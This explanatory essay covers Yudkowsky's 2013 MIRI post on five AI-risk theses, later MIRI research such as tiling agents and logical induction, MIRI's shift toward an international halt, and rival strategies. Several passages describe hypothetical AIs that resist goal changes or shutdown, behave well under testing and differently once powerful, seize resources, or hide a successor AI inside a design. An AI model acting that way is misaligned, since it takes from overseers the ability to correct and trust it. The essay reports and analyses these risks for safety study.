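# Yudkowsky's "Five Theses, Two Lemmas, and a Couple of Strategic Implications" (2013)

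## What the post argues

*Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* is a post of about a thousand words that Eliezer Yudkowsky published on 5 May 2013 on the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher and writer, co-founded the institute in 2000. By 2013 it worked on what he called Friendly AI, meaning very capable AI whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Most researchers now call that work AI alignment. The post argues from five factual claims about AI, through two intermediate conclusions, to a view of what people who worry about AI should do.

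Until early 2013, the institute was called the Singularity Institute. As MIRI (2013) explained on 30 January, Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion with the university. It had also handed its work on teaching rationality to another organisation and now planned to do only research. In April it shifted its priorities further toward mathematics. The post explains this choice, which might otherwise look odd for people who feared a catastrophe.

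Yudkowsky begins with his main concern, which is that nobody knows how to build "a self-modifying AI with known, stable preferences". The builders need to know what the system is aiming at, and those aims have to survive when the system rewrites its own program. He worries less about the wrong people building a self-improving AI, since even a well-meaning team would fail without knowing how to do this. He writes that MIRI therefore sees the problem mainly as one of doing research and getting others to do it, and much less as one of stopping bad actors.

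### The five theses

Yudkowsky calls the theses purely factual, and he took all of them from earlier work, some of it his own.

The first thesis is the intelligence explosion. An AI smart enough to improve its own algorithms, or to buy or steal a lot of server time, can become more capable by doing so, then use its new ability to gain even more. Yudkowsky claims that these gains are large and come quickly, and that the AI reaches very high intelligence before it runs out of quick improvements to make. The statistician I. J. Good had the idea in 1965, and the philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky cites, recast it as numbered premises.

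Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, relies mainly on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He also describes how it might fail, with a 10% gain yielding only 5% in the next generation and 2.5% in the one after. If that halving continued for ever, the total gain would be about 21%, whereas fifty generations of 10% gains would multiply the starting level by more than a hundred. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a technical report from the month before the post, uses a number from nuclear physics to draw the same contrast. In a pile of uranium, *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about through fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below one and grows if it is above one. The intelligence explosion thesis amounts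 to claiming that the equivalent number for an AI's quick self-improvements is well above one.

The orthogonality thesis, named by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, is that almost any set of goals can be combined with high intelligence. Yudkowsky's example is the paperclip maximiser, an agent that always chooses whatever it expects will lead to the most paperclips. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) treats intelligence and final goals as two axes of a graph, along which possible agents can vary freely. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent agent can have goals that seem absurd to everyone else.

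In his technical report, Yudkowsky argues for the thesis by construction. Suppose a system can answer the purely factual question of how many paperclips would exist if a given action were taken. If its answers are connected to something that takes the action with the highest number, the result is a paperclip maximiser, and better answers make it more powerful. It would not rewrite itself to care about something nobler, since that would mean fewer paperclips. This argument concerns which minds are possible. Bostrom adds in a note that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, especially one that respects human beings.

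The next thesis, convergent instrumental goals, is that some means help with most ends. Yudkowsky points out that anyone who wants to build a galaxy full of happy sentient beings will need matter and energy, and so will anyone who wants paperclips. The idea appeared earlier in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), where the computer scientist Steve Omohundro describes tendencies, such as a drive toward self-improvement, that he expects in sufficiently advanced AI of any design unless its designers explicitly counteract them. Bostrom's list of such goals includes staying in existence and keeping one's present goals, since an agent that loses either is less likely to achieve what it now aims at. Yudkowsky therefore sees reason to fear a very powerful AI even if it doesn't dislike people, because it may still have a use for the atoms in their bodies. But he adds that, by the orthogonality thesis, an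 AI that loves people is also possible, and it would not want to take them apart.

In the complexity of value thesis, Yudkowsky claims that human preferences have high Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. A string of a million zeros has very low complexity because a one-line program prints it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it. Yudkowsky claims that human preferences still need a long program after idealisation, when people have examined their own thinking and brought their judgements into balance. He made a similar argument in *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011).

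The *Complexity of value* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, gives a plainer version of the argument. The philosopher William Frankena listed the things that people seem to value for their own sake, and according to the entry, nobody could encode that list in one page of Python. If so, an AI with a randomly generated utility function (the rule by which it scores outcomes) has almost no chance of producing anything people would find worthwhile.

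Fragility of value is a separate claim from complexity of value. A photograph takes a long file to describe, yet a few wrong pixels do it no harm. Yudkowsky thinks human values are more like his phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right does not connect a caller to someone 90% similar to him. The thesis comes from his January 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, which imagines minds with nearly all of human value and one thing missing. A mind without boredom would replay a single best experience forever, and a mind that didn't want its feelings to be about something real would enjoy the sensation of discovery without discovering anything. He claimed that there is more than one value whose loss alone would ruin the future, but granted that this is not true of every value. The post concludes that Friendly AI has something like a pass mark, so a project cannot approach a good outcome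 in steps of 10%.

### From the theses to a strategy

Together, Yudkowsky writes, the theses "seem to imply" two lemmas, a mathematician's word for results proved on the way to something else.

Yudkowsky calls one of the two lemmas indirect normativity, after Bostrom's term. He argues that if programmers give a self-improving AI a grab-bag of aims that sound good, the outcome will be bad. For example, an AI told to make people happy would turn up the pleasure centres in their brains. Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, which the post cites here, work through a series of such cases. They imagine a "Golem Genie", immensely powerful and entirely literal, which will enforce throughout the universe whatever moral theory it receives. If it is asked to maximise pleasure, it may fill space with tiny minds, each running one blissful moment in a loop. If it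 is asked to minimise human suffering, it will find a painless way to kill everyone. If it is asked to satisfy human desires, the easiest method may be to rewire people so that they want nothing except to lie on the ground.

The lemma proposes replacing lists with indirect normativity. An indirectly normative AI would study how people decide, work out what they would want if they knew what the AI knew and understood themselves better, and act on that. Muehlhauser and Helm recommend such theories, which philosophers call ideal preference theories, as a promising approach. Yudkowsky adds that if two projects both succeeded at this, the results might be about equally good even if one project's researchers were 20% nicer and kinder. This supports his opening claim that the knowledge matters more than which reasonably decent people have it.

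The other lemma is the "large bounded extra difficulty of Friendliness". The difficulty is bounded because Friendly AI is possible. It is large partly because getting the goals right takes a lot of work and cleverness, and probably more because the rest of the program also has to meet a higher standard. Yudkowsky wants the goals to remain the same through a billion successive self-modifications. If each modification carried the same small, independent chance of corrupting the goals, that chance would have to be about one in ten billion for the goals to have a 90% chance of lasting. A project that does not care about its AI's goals does not have to meet these requirements. A careful project may therefore need an AI that is smarter about changing itself than the crudest one able to start an intelligence explosion.

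Two strategic implications follow:

1. There is a lot of work to do on indirect normativity and on stable self-improvement, meaning self-modification that leaves an AI's goals unchanged. Much of it is so basic that nobody could describe how to do these things even with infinite computing power. Basic research is slow, so it should begin as early as possible.
2. Some Friendly AI project needs an advantage over its less careful competitors, so that it finishes before one of them hacks together something sloppier. Yudkowsky suspects that bringing together the smartest researchers may matter more here than giant supercomputers. He does not want to leave the advantage to chance, because by default the careless projects have it.

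### What holds the argument together

Yudkowsky only partly spells out which thesis supports which lemma. The clearest link is his statement that indirect normativity "is how you deal with Complexity and Fragility". Programmers might be able to list good aims directly if human values had a short description, or if those values were robust enough that a rough description would do.

The extra difficulty of building a Friendly AI rests mainly on the intelligence explosion and orthogonality. An explosion would put the AI's goals through many rewrites in a short time. Orthogonality makes a Friendly AI possible, but it also means we can't expect an AI that starts with bad goals to drop them as it gets smarter. Complexity of value adds to the difficulty by making the goals hard to specify. Neither lemma depends much on convergent instrumental goals, but they explain why failure would be dangerous,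 because a very powerful AI with slightly wrong goals would compete with people for everything they need.

Even with all five theses granted, the strategy needs more. At least three further premises do a good deal of the work.

- *Self-improvement may start in systems too crude to preserve their own goals.* Yudkowsky says this only inside the extra-difficulty lemma, where he mentions AIs that rewrite themselves by genetic algorithms, programs that make random changes and keep the ones that score well. A sufficiently smart AI would protect its goals without special help, he thinks, so the careful project's handicap depends on explosions that begin earlier than that. In the technical report he reasons from evolution, which produced human intelligence with no foresight at all. His median guess there is that an explosion needs much more than an improved genetic algorithm, and significantly less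 than a fast, parallel copy of the mathematician John von Neumann. Chalmers also allows for a start below human level, but finds it "not obvious" that such systems will exist.
- *Foundational work done early will fit the AI that somebody eventually builds.* In 2013 nobody knew what that AI would look like. The case for an early start assumes that results about goals and self-modification in general will carry over to the particular design. It also assumes a design with a definite set of preferences for a rewrite to preserve or lose.
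- *A careful project can get ahead.* Such a project might have its AI prove each change to itself correct before making it, and Yudkowsky's report concedes that this would be a significant handicap even for a team with better hardware or smarter researchers. Whether anyone could give a "nice" project enough of a lead is a question the report leaves open. If better algorithms count for most, the project needs the best researchers; if hardware does, it needs the most computing power.

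Yudkowsky assigns no probabilities to his theses, lemmas or implications. He indicates how strong he considers the inference only with the phrase "seem to imply", and a reader cannot tell which step he trusts least.

### Earlier and later versions of the case

The post is one of several attempts by MIRI to state its case briefly. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, from April 2013, already summarizes the "core theses" in section 1.3, but lists four where the post has five. The missing thesis, fragility, appears much later in a footnote as a "subthesis" of complexity, with the same phone number example. The summary's conclusion is also more modest than the post's. Yudkowsky says there that the four theses together make it matter enormously whether anyone solves two design problems before the first AI undergoes an intelligence explosion: giving a self-improving AI stable goals, and transferring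 human values into it. He does not call for an early start or favour a particular project in the summary.

Nate Soares, who had just become MIRI's executive director, tried again in July 2015 with *Four Background Claims*. He names Yudkowsky's post as a related one, but rebuilds the argument from lower down:

1. Humans have a general ability to solve problems across many domains.
2. AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans.
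3. If they do, their decisions will shape the future.
4. Highly intelligent AI systems will not be beneficial by default.

This version includes orthogonality and convergent goals but doesn't name them. In one of Soares's examples, an AI's goal is to cure cancer, and the shortest route may involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting any attempt to alter the AI. The AI would change its goal only if it predicted that the change would lead to a cure.

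Soares's post drops the intelligence explosion as a premise. It mentions an AI improving its own software only once, at the end of a list of ways an AI might gain an advantage, after manipulating people, acquiring hardware and copying itself. It also drops the complexity and fragility of value, and indirect normativity. It keeps only the general statement of the extra-difficulty lemma, that a beneficial AI poses technical challenges "over and above" those of a powerful one. It leaves out the project with a head start too, although Soares was saving the question of what work to do for his next post. Here he remarks only that safety research gets little effort compared with the billions of dollars going into AI capabilities.

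Unlike Yudkowsky, Soares also presented and answered an opposing view under each claim and said where he was least sure. His main doubt was whether an AI could gain a decisive technological or strategic advantage over humanity, though he still expected that it could.

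## The research MIRI chose, and how it ended

MIRI had already chosen its research when Yudkowsky wrote the post. About three weeks earlier, in April 2013, it had announced in *MIRI's Strategy for 2013* that it would put less effort into public outreach and shift its research toward the mathematics of Friendly AI. The theses explain only part of that choice, and much of the rest came from MIRI's circumstances as a small non-profit.

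### Why mathematics

The theses give a reason to work on Friendly AI, but they do not favour mathematics over other work on the problem. The complexity and fragility of value arguably favour philosophy, since they are the reason for indirect normativity, and MIRI classed the extrapolation of human values as a philosophy problem that nobody could yet state precisely. Of the two jobs the post names, MIRI mostly worked on stable self-improvement, which it could already write down as mathematics.

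The practical reasons mattered more. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was doing more outreach, a new centre at Cambridge was starting to, and MIRI could not match the prestige of either university. Strategy research, the study of how AI will develop and which interventions would help, seemed valuable to MIRI if done well. But few people could do it, good philosophy was hard to buy with money, and newcomers had trouble catching up because most of the existing analysis was unwritten.

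Mathematics, by contrast, could get academic attention. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, commented on one MIRI draft within hours of MIRI posting it. MIRI observed that strategy research rests on assumptions other researchers may not share, including value fragility and the orthogonality thesis. So part of the appeal of the mathematics was that a mathematician could work on a well-defined problem without accepting those assumptions.

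### The Löbian obstacle

MIRI's most clearly defined problem was the Löbian obstacle. In June 2013 Yudkowsky released *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, a draft of about 20,000 words written with Marcello Herreshoff of Google. An agent "tiles" if it will approve building agents much like itself, with similar goals, which will in turn approve building others. An AI that rewrites its own program is in effect building a successor, so stable self-improvement requires agents that tile.

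Suppose an agent reasons in a mathematical theory T, meaning a set of axioms and rules strong enough for arithmetic. It takes an action only once it has a proof in T that the action is safe, in the sense that the action either achieves the agent's goal or changes nothing important. One possible action is to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T. By reading the successor's program, the agent can prove that the successor will act only on proofs in T. What it needs to prove is that the successor's actions will be safe. To get from one to the other, T must contain this step for every relevant statement φ:

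*If T proves φ, then φ.*

The agent can't avoid the step by checking the successor's proofs in advance. If the agent could predict everything the successor would do, the successor would hardly be smarter than the agent, and there would be little point in building it.

The step looks harmless to anyone who believes T. However, the logician Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", then T also proves φ itself. Nate Soares gives the proof in his *Walkthrough of the Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Because T can describe its own proofs, it can form a sentence L that reads "if T proves L, then φ". The argument then goes as follows:

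1. Suppose T proves L. Then T can also prove that it has done so, and the two together give it a proof of φ. T can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if T proves L, then T proves φ".
2. Add the step the agent wants, "if T proves φ, then φ". The two statements combine into "if T proves L, then φ".
3. But that is L. So T has proved L, and can confirm that it has.
4. L says that φ holds if T proves L. Therefore T proves φ.

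The argument assumes nothing about φ, so it works even when φ is false. If T contains the step for every action a successor might take, T proves every such action safe, including disastrous ones, and the agent's safety check no longer excludes anything. The result, as *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) puts it, is that a proof system can't trust itself "except when it already knows the answer".

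One workaround is to give each successor a weaker theory. Call ordinary arithmetic T₀. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, and let T₂ be T₁ plus the same assumption about T₁. Löb's theorem permits this because none of these theories includes that assumption about itself. An agent that uses T₂ can approve a successor that uses T₁, which can approve a successor that uses T₀. The third agent has no such assumption, so it cannot approve even an exact copy of itself, and the chain ends. Starting with a higher-numbered theory makes the chain longer but still finite. Soares points out that even an agent that starts above all the numbered levels must give its successor one of them, so its chain is finite too.

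Yudkowsky asks for goals that survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". One could in principle define a chain of a billion and one theories, so the number alone does not rule out the plan. The deeper problem is that each agent in the chain can prove less than the one before, although self-improvement is supposed to make agents more capable. Soares illustrates the loss with a game in which a player cuts heads off a hydra that grows new ones. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that the player wins against a hydra of any particular height. It cannot prove that the player wins at every height, but it can with the added assumption that its own proofs are correct. When an agent passes a weaker theory to its successor, the successor loses results like this one.

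The billion rewrites are also why MIRI wanted proof. Each rewrite left almost no room for error, so testing and expert judgement looked far too unreliable, and formal proof was the obvious candidate for a more reliable method.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft contains two partial solutions. In the first, each theory in an infinite series trusts the next on a condition that holds at every step, though the theory cannot prove that it always will. An agent built this way can approve equally strong successors, but it also believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction. The second solution, by Benja Fallenstein, adds a number *k* whose size the agent does not know. When a successor proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, its parent may conclude that the action is safe for *k* − 1 steps. Someone outside the system can see that *k* may be arbitrarily large. Soares considers both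 solutions technical victories, but he does not think either gives a real agent a sensible set of beliefs, since it is unclear what *k* would mean to such an agent.

The problem attracted outsiders, as MIRI had hoped. In December 2013 the mathematician Nik Weaver addressed it in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*. He suggested letting the successor prove theorems but not act, which turns the problem into one he could already handle. For a machine that changes its own code, this could mean limiting which parts it may rewrite. He found the problem much harder if the successor has to be able to act.

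### Probabilities instead of proofs

MIRI's other approach was to give up certainty. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown that no sufficiently expressive language can define truth for its own sentences. Paul Christiano, then at Berkeley, had the idea that a language might still be able to express the probabilities of its own sentences. He, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász worked on it at a week-long workshop in November 2012. Several versions failed before one seemed to work, a day after the workshop was due to end. MIRI announced the result the following March in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013).

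In *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." If you give the sentence a probability of 29%, it is true, and if you give it 30%, it is false. Christiano's approach lets a system have arbitrarily precise, but never exact, information about its own probabilities. The system is then certain that its probability for the sentence is extremely close to 30%, and assigns about a 30% chance to that probability being slightly below 30%. This avoids the contradiction. The proof showed that such an assignment of probabilities exists, but gave no way to compute one. Nobody had shown how a self-modifying agent would use it either, and Yudkowsky said that the Löbian obstacle remained.

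The high point of this work came later. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that a computer could in principle run. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them while a slower process looks for proofs. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of 50%. The algorithm sets its prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on losses can make unlimited profits from it.

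Many good properties follow from that one condition. For example, if the far digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to assign a probability of about 10% to a particular one being a 7. It also develops accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, and learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. That is close to what a self-improving agent needs. But Garrabrant and colleagues call their method "ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, many of its guarantees hold only in the very long run, and it does not make decisions, including whether to rewrite itself.

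Others have kept working on the problem. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) start from Stuart Armstrong's 2013 observation that the Löbian obstacle does not apply to agents who reason with probabilities. They sketch basic results on when agents that maximise expected utility (the average value of outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) will tile. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) stays with logic and offers two systems for knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. So the problem was real, but it affects agents that require proof. It may go away for agents that accept less, though they lose the near-certainty that made proof attractive.

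It is also doubtful how much of this applies to the AI that people build. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) pointed out that AI's recent successes had come from moving away from logic toward statistical learning. A neural network trained on data has no theory T in which it proves its actions safe. MIRI hoped its results would clear up basic confusions, and did not expect them to become components of such a system. The benefit therefore depends on somebody later turning the clearer ideas into a method for real systems, which is still far from having an AI whose goals survive a billion rewrites.

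### The first years of the plan

Under the new plan, MIRI held five workshops in 2013 with 35 different researchers, according to *2013 in Review* by Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director. The April workshop lasted three weeks, but only five of its twelve participants stayed throughout. A workshop in December led to seven technical reports. MIRI finished the year with five full-time staff, of whom only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

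Muehlhauser thought MIRI had produced about as much public-facing Friendly AI research in 2013 as in the previous thirteen years, and possibly more. He called this good but not surprising, because MIRI had not focused on producing such work before. He added that, counting unpublished work, Yudkowsky alone had done far more between 2000 and 2012 than MIRI and its workshops did in 2013.

His review also casts some doubt on the case for mathematics. The workshops introduced many people to the problems, but led to less independent work than he had hoped. The strong researchers he wanted to recruit often complained that MIRI's work was not formal or clear enough. He still thought that outsiders could do much of the research as ordinary mathematics, but he found that people made more progress when they thought of it as Friendly AI research. Those who didn't could work all day on something closely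 related without producing anything useful for Friendly AI. If so, MIRI had overestimated in April how useful it was that mathematicians could ignore the theses.

None of this changed the plan. In *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014), MIRI said that it had "tested and validated" its new focus and that it was time to scale up. It aimed to raise $1.7 million that year. It conceded, though, that newcomers found it hard to contribute at workshops.

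### From unpublished research to a halt

In 2017 MIRI started a second programme alongside the mathematics. MIRI's *2018 update: our new research directions* (2018), published under Soares's name, describes an attempt to find new foundations for optimisation, the process by which a system searches for better solutions. Today's neural networks learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce its errors. MIRI wanted an alternative that people could understand and direct from the start. This programme would have supplied a different kind of AI to build, whereas the 2013 mathematics was supposed to apply to any AI.

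MIRI kept most of the results private. Soares feared that a real understanding of how to direct AI might also help people make it more powerful, and he reported that researchers thought more freely when they did not have to worry about publishing. He accepted that secrecy would make it harder to recruit people, raise money and get useful criticism. It also means that outsiders can judge the programme only by what MIRI says about it. Soares said he had "stumbled across" a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, and promised to publish a paper on it eventually.

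In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody involved expected the new research to die soon. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, he reported that it had "largely failed", because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. He did not know whether the cause was their execution, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They gave up partly because they were moving too slowly for how soon they expected very capable AI. By then MIRI was spending a little over $7.4 million a year.

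This verdict was about the programme begun in 2017. The older mathematical work continued, and in the same update MIRI praised new results on models of agency and on how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. Still, the verdict bears on the post's call for an early start, because seven years after the post, MIRI's leaders thought their main line of research was too slow to be worth continuing.

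In 2023, MIRI's main aim became getting the major governments to agree to halt progress toward AI smarter than humans. It also put more effort into explaining the danger to policymakers and the public. It continued its research, but at a lower priority. MIRI had lost much of its remaining hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and it had been surprised by how sensibly people outside the field responded to its warnings.

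In November 2025 four members of MIRI's technical governance team, including Scher and Abecassis, published a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The paper proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations, a limit some well-known models had already exceeded, and monitor runs above 10²². Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end AI chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the rules harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

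A newsletter from mid-2026, *Announcing: AI StopWatch*, shows the same priorities. The outreach that MIRI cut in 2013 is now most of what it does. MIRI describes its work since the change, which it dates here to 2024, as informing policymakers and the public about the risks and the need for a global halt. It had started a daily news service about AI and published an article in *The Hill* calling on the US government to lead the way to a halt.

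The post put research ahead of stopping bad actors, whereas the treaty would stop everyone, including the well-meaning. Yet the diagnosis is nearly the same, since Scher and colleagues also argue that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI human values. In 2013 MIRI wanted to work out how to do it, but it later stopped expecting anyone to succeed in time and concluded that building should stop. It also dropped the post's idea of a careful project with a head start, and Scher and colleagues consider preventing superintelligence until the risks are under control "the only acceptable solution".

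### Which theses MIRI still holds

MIRI's conclusion about the danger is, if anything, stronger than it was in 2013. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with anything like current methods and understanding would lead to human extinction. The treaty proposal quotes that claim at the start, and its overview of the risks shows which of the five theses MIRI's argument still depends on.

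The thesis about convergent instrumental goals has changed least. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014) argued that superintelligent agents would by default have reasons to take resources that people use, since "nearly all goals can be better met with more resources". Scher and colleagues likewise say that AIs might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave out human survival, or deliberately, to stop people from building rival AIs. They also assume orthogonality, because they describe extremely capable AIs whose goals leave out human survival.

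Scher and colleagues keep a weaker form of the intelligence explosion thesis. They say AIs may take over AI research and produce far more capable successors within months or a few years, but their case for a halt does not depend on this.

Complexity and fragility of value have mostly dropped out of the overview. In 2013, Yudkowsky worried that programmers would write down the wrong goals. Scher and colleagues start from the earlier difficulty that developers cannot write goals into a modern AI at all. Its behaviour comes from billions or trillions of numbers set by training, and no one can adjust those by hand to give it a chosen goal. MIRI had already narrowed its aims in 2018, when Soares said that the new research might meet the basic requirements for aligning AI on limited tasks, but not all those for an independent AI that acts on idealised human wishes. Yudkowsky's post had proposed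 indirect normativity for that more ambitious kind of AI.

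## Rival strategies, and how fast AI improves itself

MIRI gave up its main line of research because the work was too slow for the time it expected to have. Critics had objected to the plan much earlier, on other grounds. Some wanted to make learning systems safe, since people were building those, and to leave the hardest problems until better AI could help with them. Others thought nobody should race to build a Friendly AI and that people should work on delaying AI instead. Many of these critics accepted a good part of the five theses, so they disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about strategy. Whether either alternative could work depends on how fast AI can improve itself, because a sudden intelligence explosion would leave no time to use better AI for safety work and would give little warning to anyone enforcing a delay.

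### Making learned systems safe

On 27 October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three sceptics to argue about MIRI's strategy. Holden Karnofsky was co-head of GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Jacob Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, and Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, was a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics there. MIRI later published an edited transcript.

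They first disagreed about whether safety has to be designed in from the start. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing useful results to "a random AGI project 30 years from now" that was about to destroy the world. He thought the builders would need to have worked with safety in mind all along. Muehlhauser compared this to autopilot software, which engineers structure differently from ordinary programs because they need guarantees about its behaviour. Steinhardt thought that the more technical work people do on safety, the later in a project they can add it.

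Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a neural-network vision system built by Google if nobody fully understood how it worked inside. Yudkowsky said he would be "basically happy" with that, provided that the learning algorithm was well understood and the system only formed beliefs about the world. He wanted rigour in the parts that choose actions and control self-modification, where one error could permanently change the AI's purpose. His answer allowed opaque learning in much of the system, a larger concession than it may have seemed, but it assumed that a builder could keep the opaque parts separate from those that needed rigour. In today's language models, training shapes perception, planning and the choice of actions within one network, so there is no distinct core to build more carefully.

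The second dispute was about testing. Yudkowsky said he would trust a statistical guarantee about the next draw from a barrel after a thousand draws, provided the barrel's contents never change. But a real-world trial after ten thousand simulated ones is different, because it doesn't come from the same barrel. A superintelligent AI would also have options that it never had during testing. He imagined an AI that wants people to smile. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by making people happy, so it passes every test. Once it is strong enough to make smiling faces directly, it fills the world with them.

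Steinhardt and Amodei found this implausible. They thought an AI that relied on such a shallow connection would fail long before it became powerful, because the world changes constantly and a working system has to cope. Yudkowsky replied that the AI in his example had understood the world perfectly well, and that the programmers had misunderstood the AI. A false belief leads to failed predictions, so "reality bites back" and the system can correct itself. An AI with the wrong goal gets no such correction, since it succeeds by its own standard. When Amodei suggested that being safe and working properly might go together, Yudkowsky agreed that a safe AI has to work, but saw no reason why "to actually work it has to be safe".

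Statisticians would accept the first half of that argument, because a guarantee covers only the conditions it was derived for. How much this matters depends on how abruptly the conditions change. If AI becomes more capable in small steps, developers can test it at each one, and the last step before a dangerous level may look much like the step before it. Yudkowsky expected a jump. He also said that if Friendly AI turned out to be much easier than he expected, it would be because people could see what an AI was thinking more easily than he thought. Amodei called that the linchpin of the debate.

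The third dispute was about when to do the work. Karnofsky thought the problem was so hard that a small team had essentially no chance without better tools, and that "the correct laboratory is the laboratory where you're able to poke your AI". He therefore wanted to wait for AI that could help, preferably AI that answers questions or proposes plans and leaves people to act on them. Yudkowsky gives two main objections in MIRI's published summary of the disagreements. By the time the tools are good enough, there may be no time left to use them, and an AI able to help that much may not itself be safe. During the conversation, he illustrated the second objection with an AI asked to design a protein facility to cure malaria. The design works, but it includes the seed of another AI, labelled "malaria curing efficiency modulator", and the full explanation is too long for anyone to follow. Amodei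 thought that good tools for inspecting the AI's plans would catch this.

In 2017, Daniel Dewey made a careful case for putting money elsewhere. He led technical AI safety work at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large funder, and he assessed what MIRI called highly reliable agent design, the attempt to describe reasoning and decision-making completely and from first principles. Dewey agreed with MIRI that mistakes in an advanced AI's design could be catastrophic, and that people should be very worried if they had no convincing account of what such a system was doing, but he doubted that this research would provide one.

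He put the chance that it would apply to advanced AI at about 25%. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. He was also troubled that so few AI researchers supported the work, and that even some who took the risks seriously did not. For these two reasons, he estimated that if the research matured while little other alignment work was done, it would have about a 20% chance of significantly helping people build aligned AI in time. He was about 75% confident that other approaches were more promising, above all training AI to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. That lowered his final estimate to about 10%.

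These numbers are judgements, and Dewey acknowledged a weakness in one of them. MIRI's work on decision theory also had few supporters among philosophers, yet he believed it was good, so a lack of supporters might partly reflect MIRI's distance from academia. A 10% chance of helping to avert a catastrophe can still be worth funding, and he thought MIRI was about the right size. Yudkowsky had been nearly as doubtful in 2013 that the research would apply. He told Steinhardt that the Löbian obstacle might never arise in the AI that people eventually built, and that it was valuable because it was precise enough for others to work on.

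Later developments favour Dewey on where the tools would come from. The leading systems are trained networks, and companies use human feedback as a standard part of training. How well this works is less settled. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs*, a March 2026 opinion piece, observes that by several measures models have become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes.

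The strategy may also have made the problem more urgent. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind and OpenAI researcher, argues that "pragmatic alignment" work helped the three leading AI companies push toward human-level AI in the name of safety. People who study learned systems to make them safe need capable systems to study, and a method that makes a model do what users want also makes it a better product. If Ngo is right, some of the people who planned to wait for better tools were also helping to bring the deadline forward.

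### Delaying AI

Yudkowsky argues in the post that a careful project needs an advantage over careless ones. Speeding up the careful project or slowing down the others could provide it, and the theses don't favour speeding up over slowing down. In October 2013, Karnofsky raised the possibility of slowing the others down. He said that governments had taken control of dangerous technologies before, and that powerful people would listen once they heard that AI mattered to national security. Yudkowsky doubted that politicians could understand the danger at all. When MIRI later turned to policy, its position was much closer to Karnofsky's.

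Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, had been urging alternatives to the Friendly AI plan since 2004. In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025) he argues that the plan was bad on what people knew in 2013, even if alignment had turned out to be technically easy:

- The AI would have acted on MIRI's own theory of what morality is, at a time when philosophers had reached no agreement on the subject.
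- A small team could not have been confident of finding every hidden safety problem. If its members were cautious they would never have switched the AI on, which made the plan pointless. If they switched it on anyway, they were reckless.
- Success would have given a small group power over the whole world, which most people would not have agreed to.
- Other builders, DeepMind and OpenAI among them, took up the race because of MIRI's example, as anyone could have foreseen, and people who wanted a pause then found it harder to get a hearing.

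He preferred to hold AI back while increasing human intelligence, for example by selecting embryos, so that a later, more capable generation could take on the problem.

Yudkowsky supports the point about hidden problems with an example from cryptography. Researchers have published proofs that a method is secure, and the whole field has checked them, but years later somebody has broken the method because the proof relied on a false assumption about what an attacker could do. Cryptographic security is a simple and well-studied problem compared with Friendly AI. One commenter objected that experts still build systems that are probably secure, so the failures of overconfident people do not show that nobody can ever know enough.

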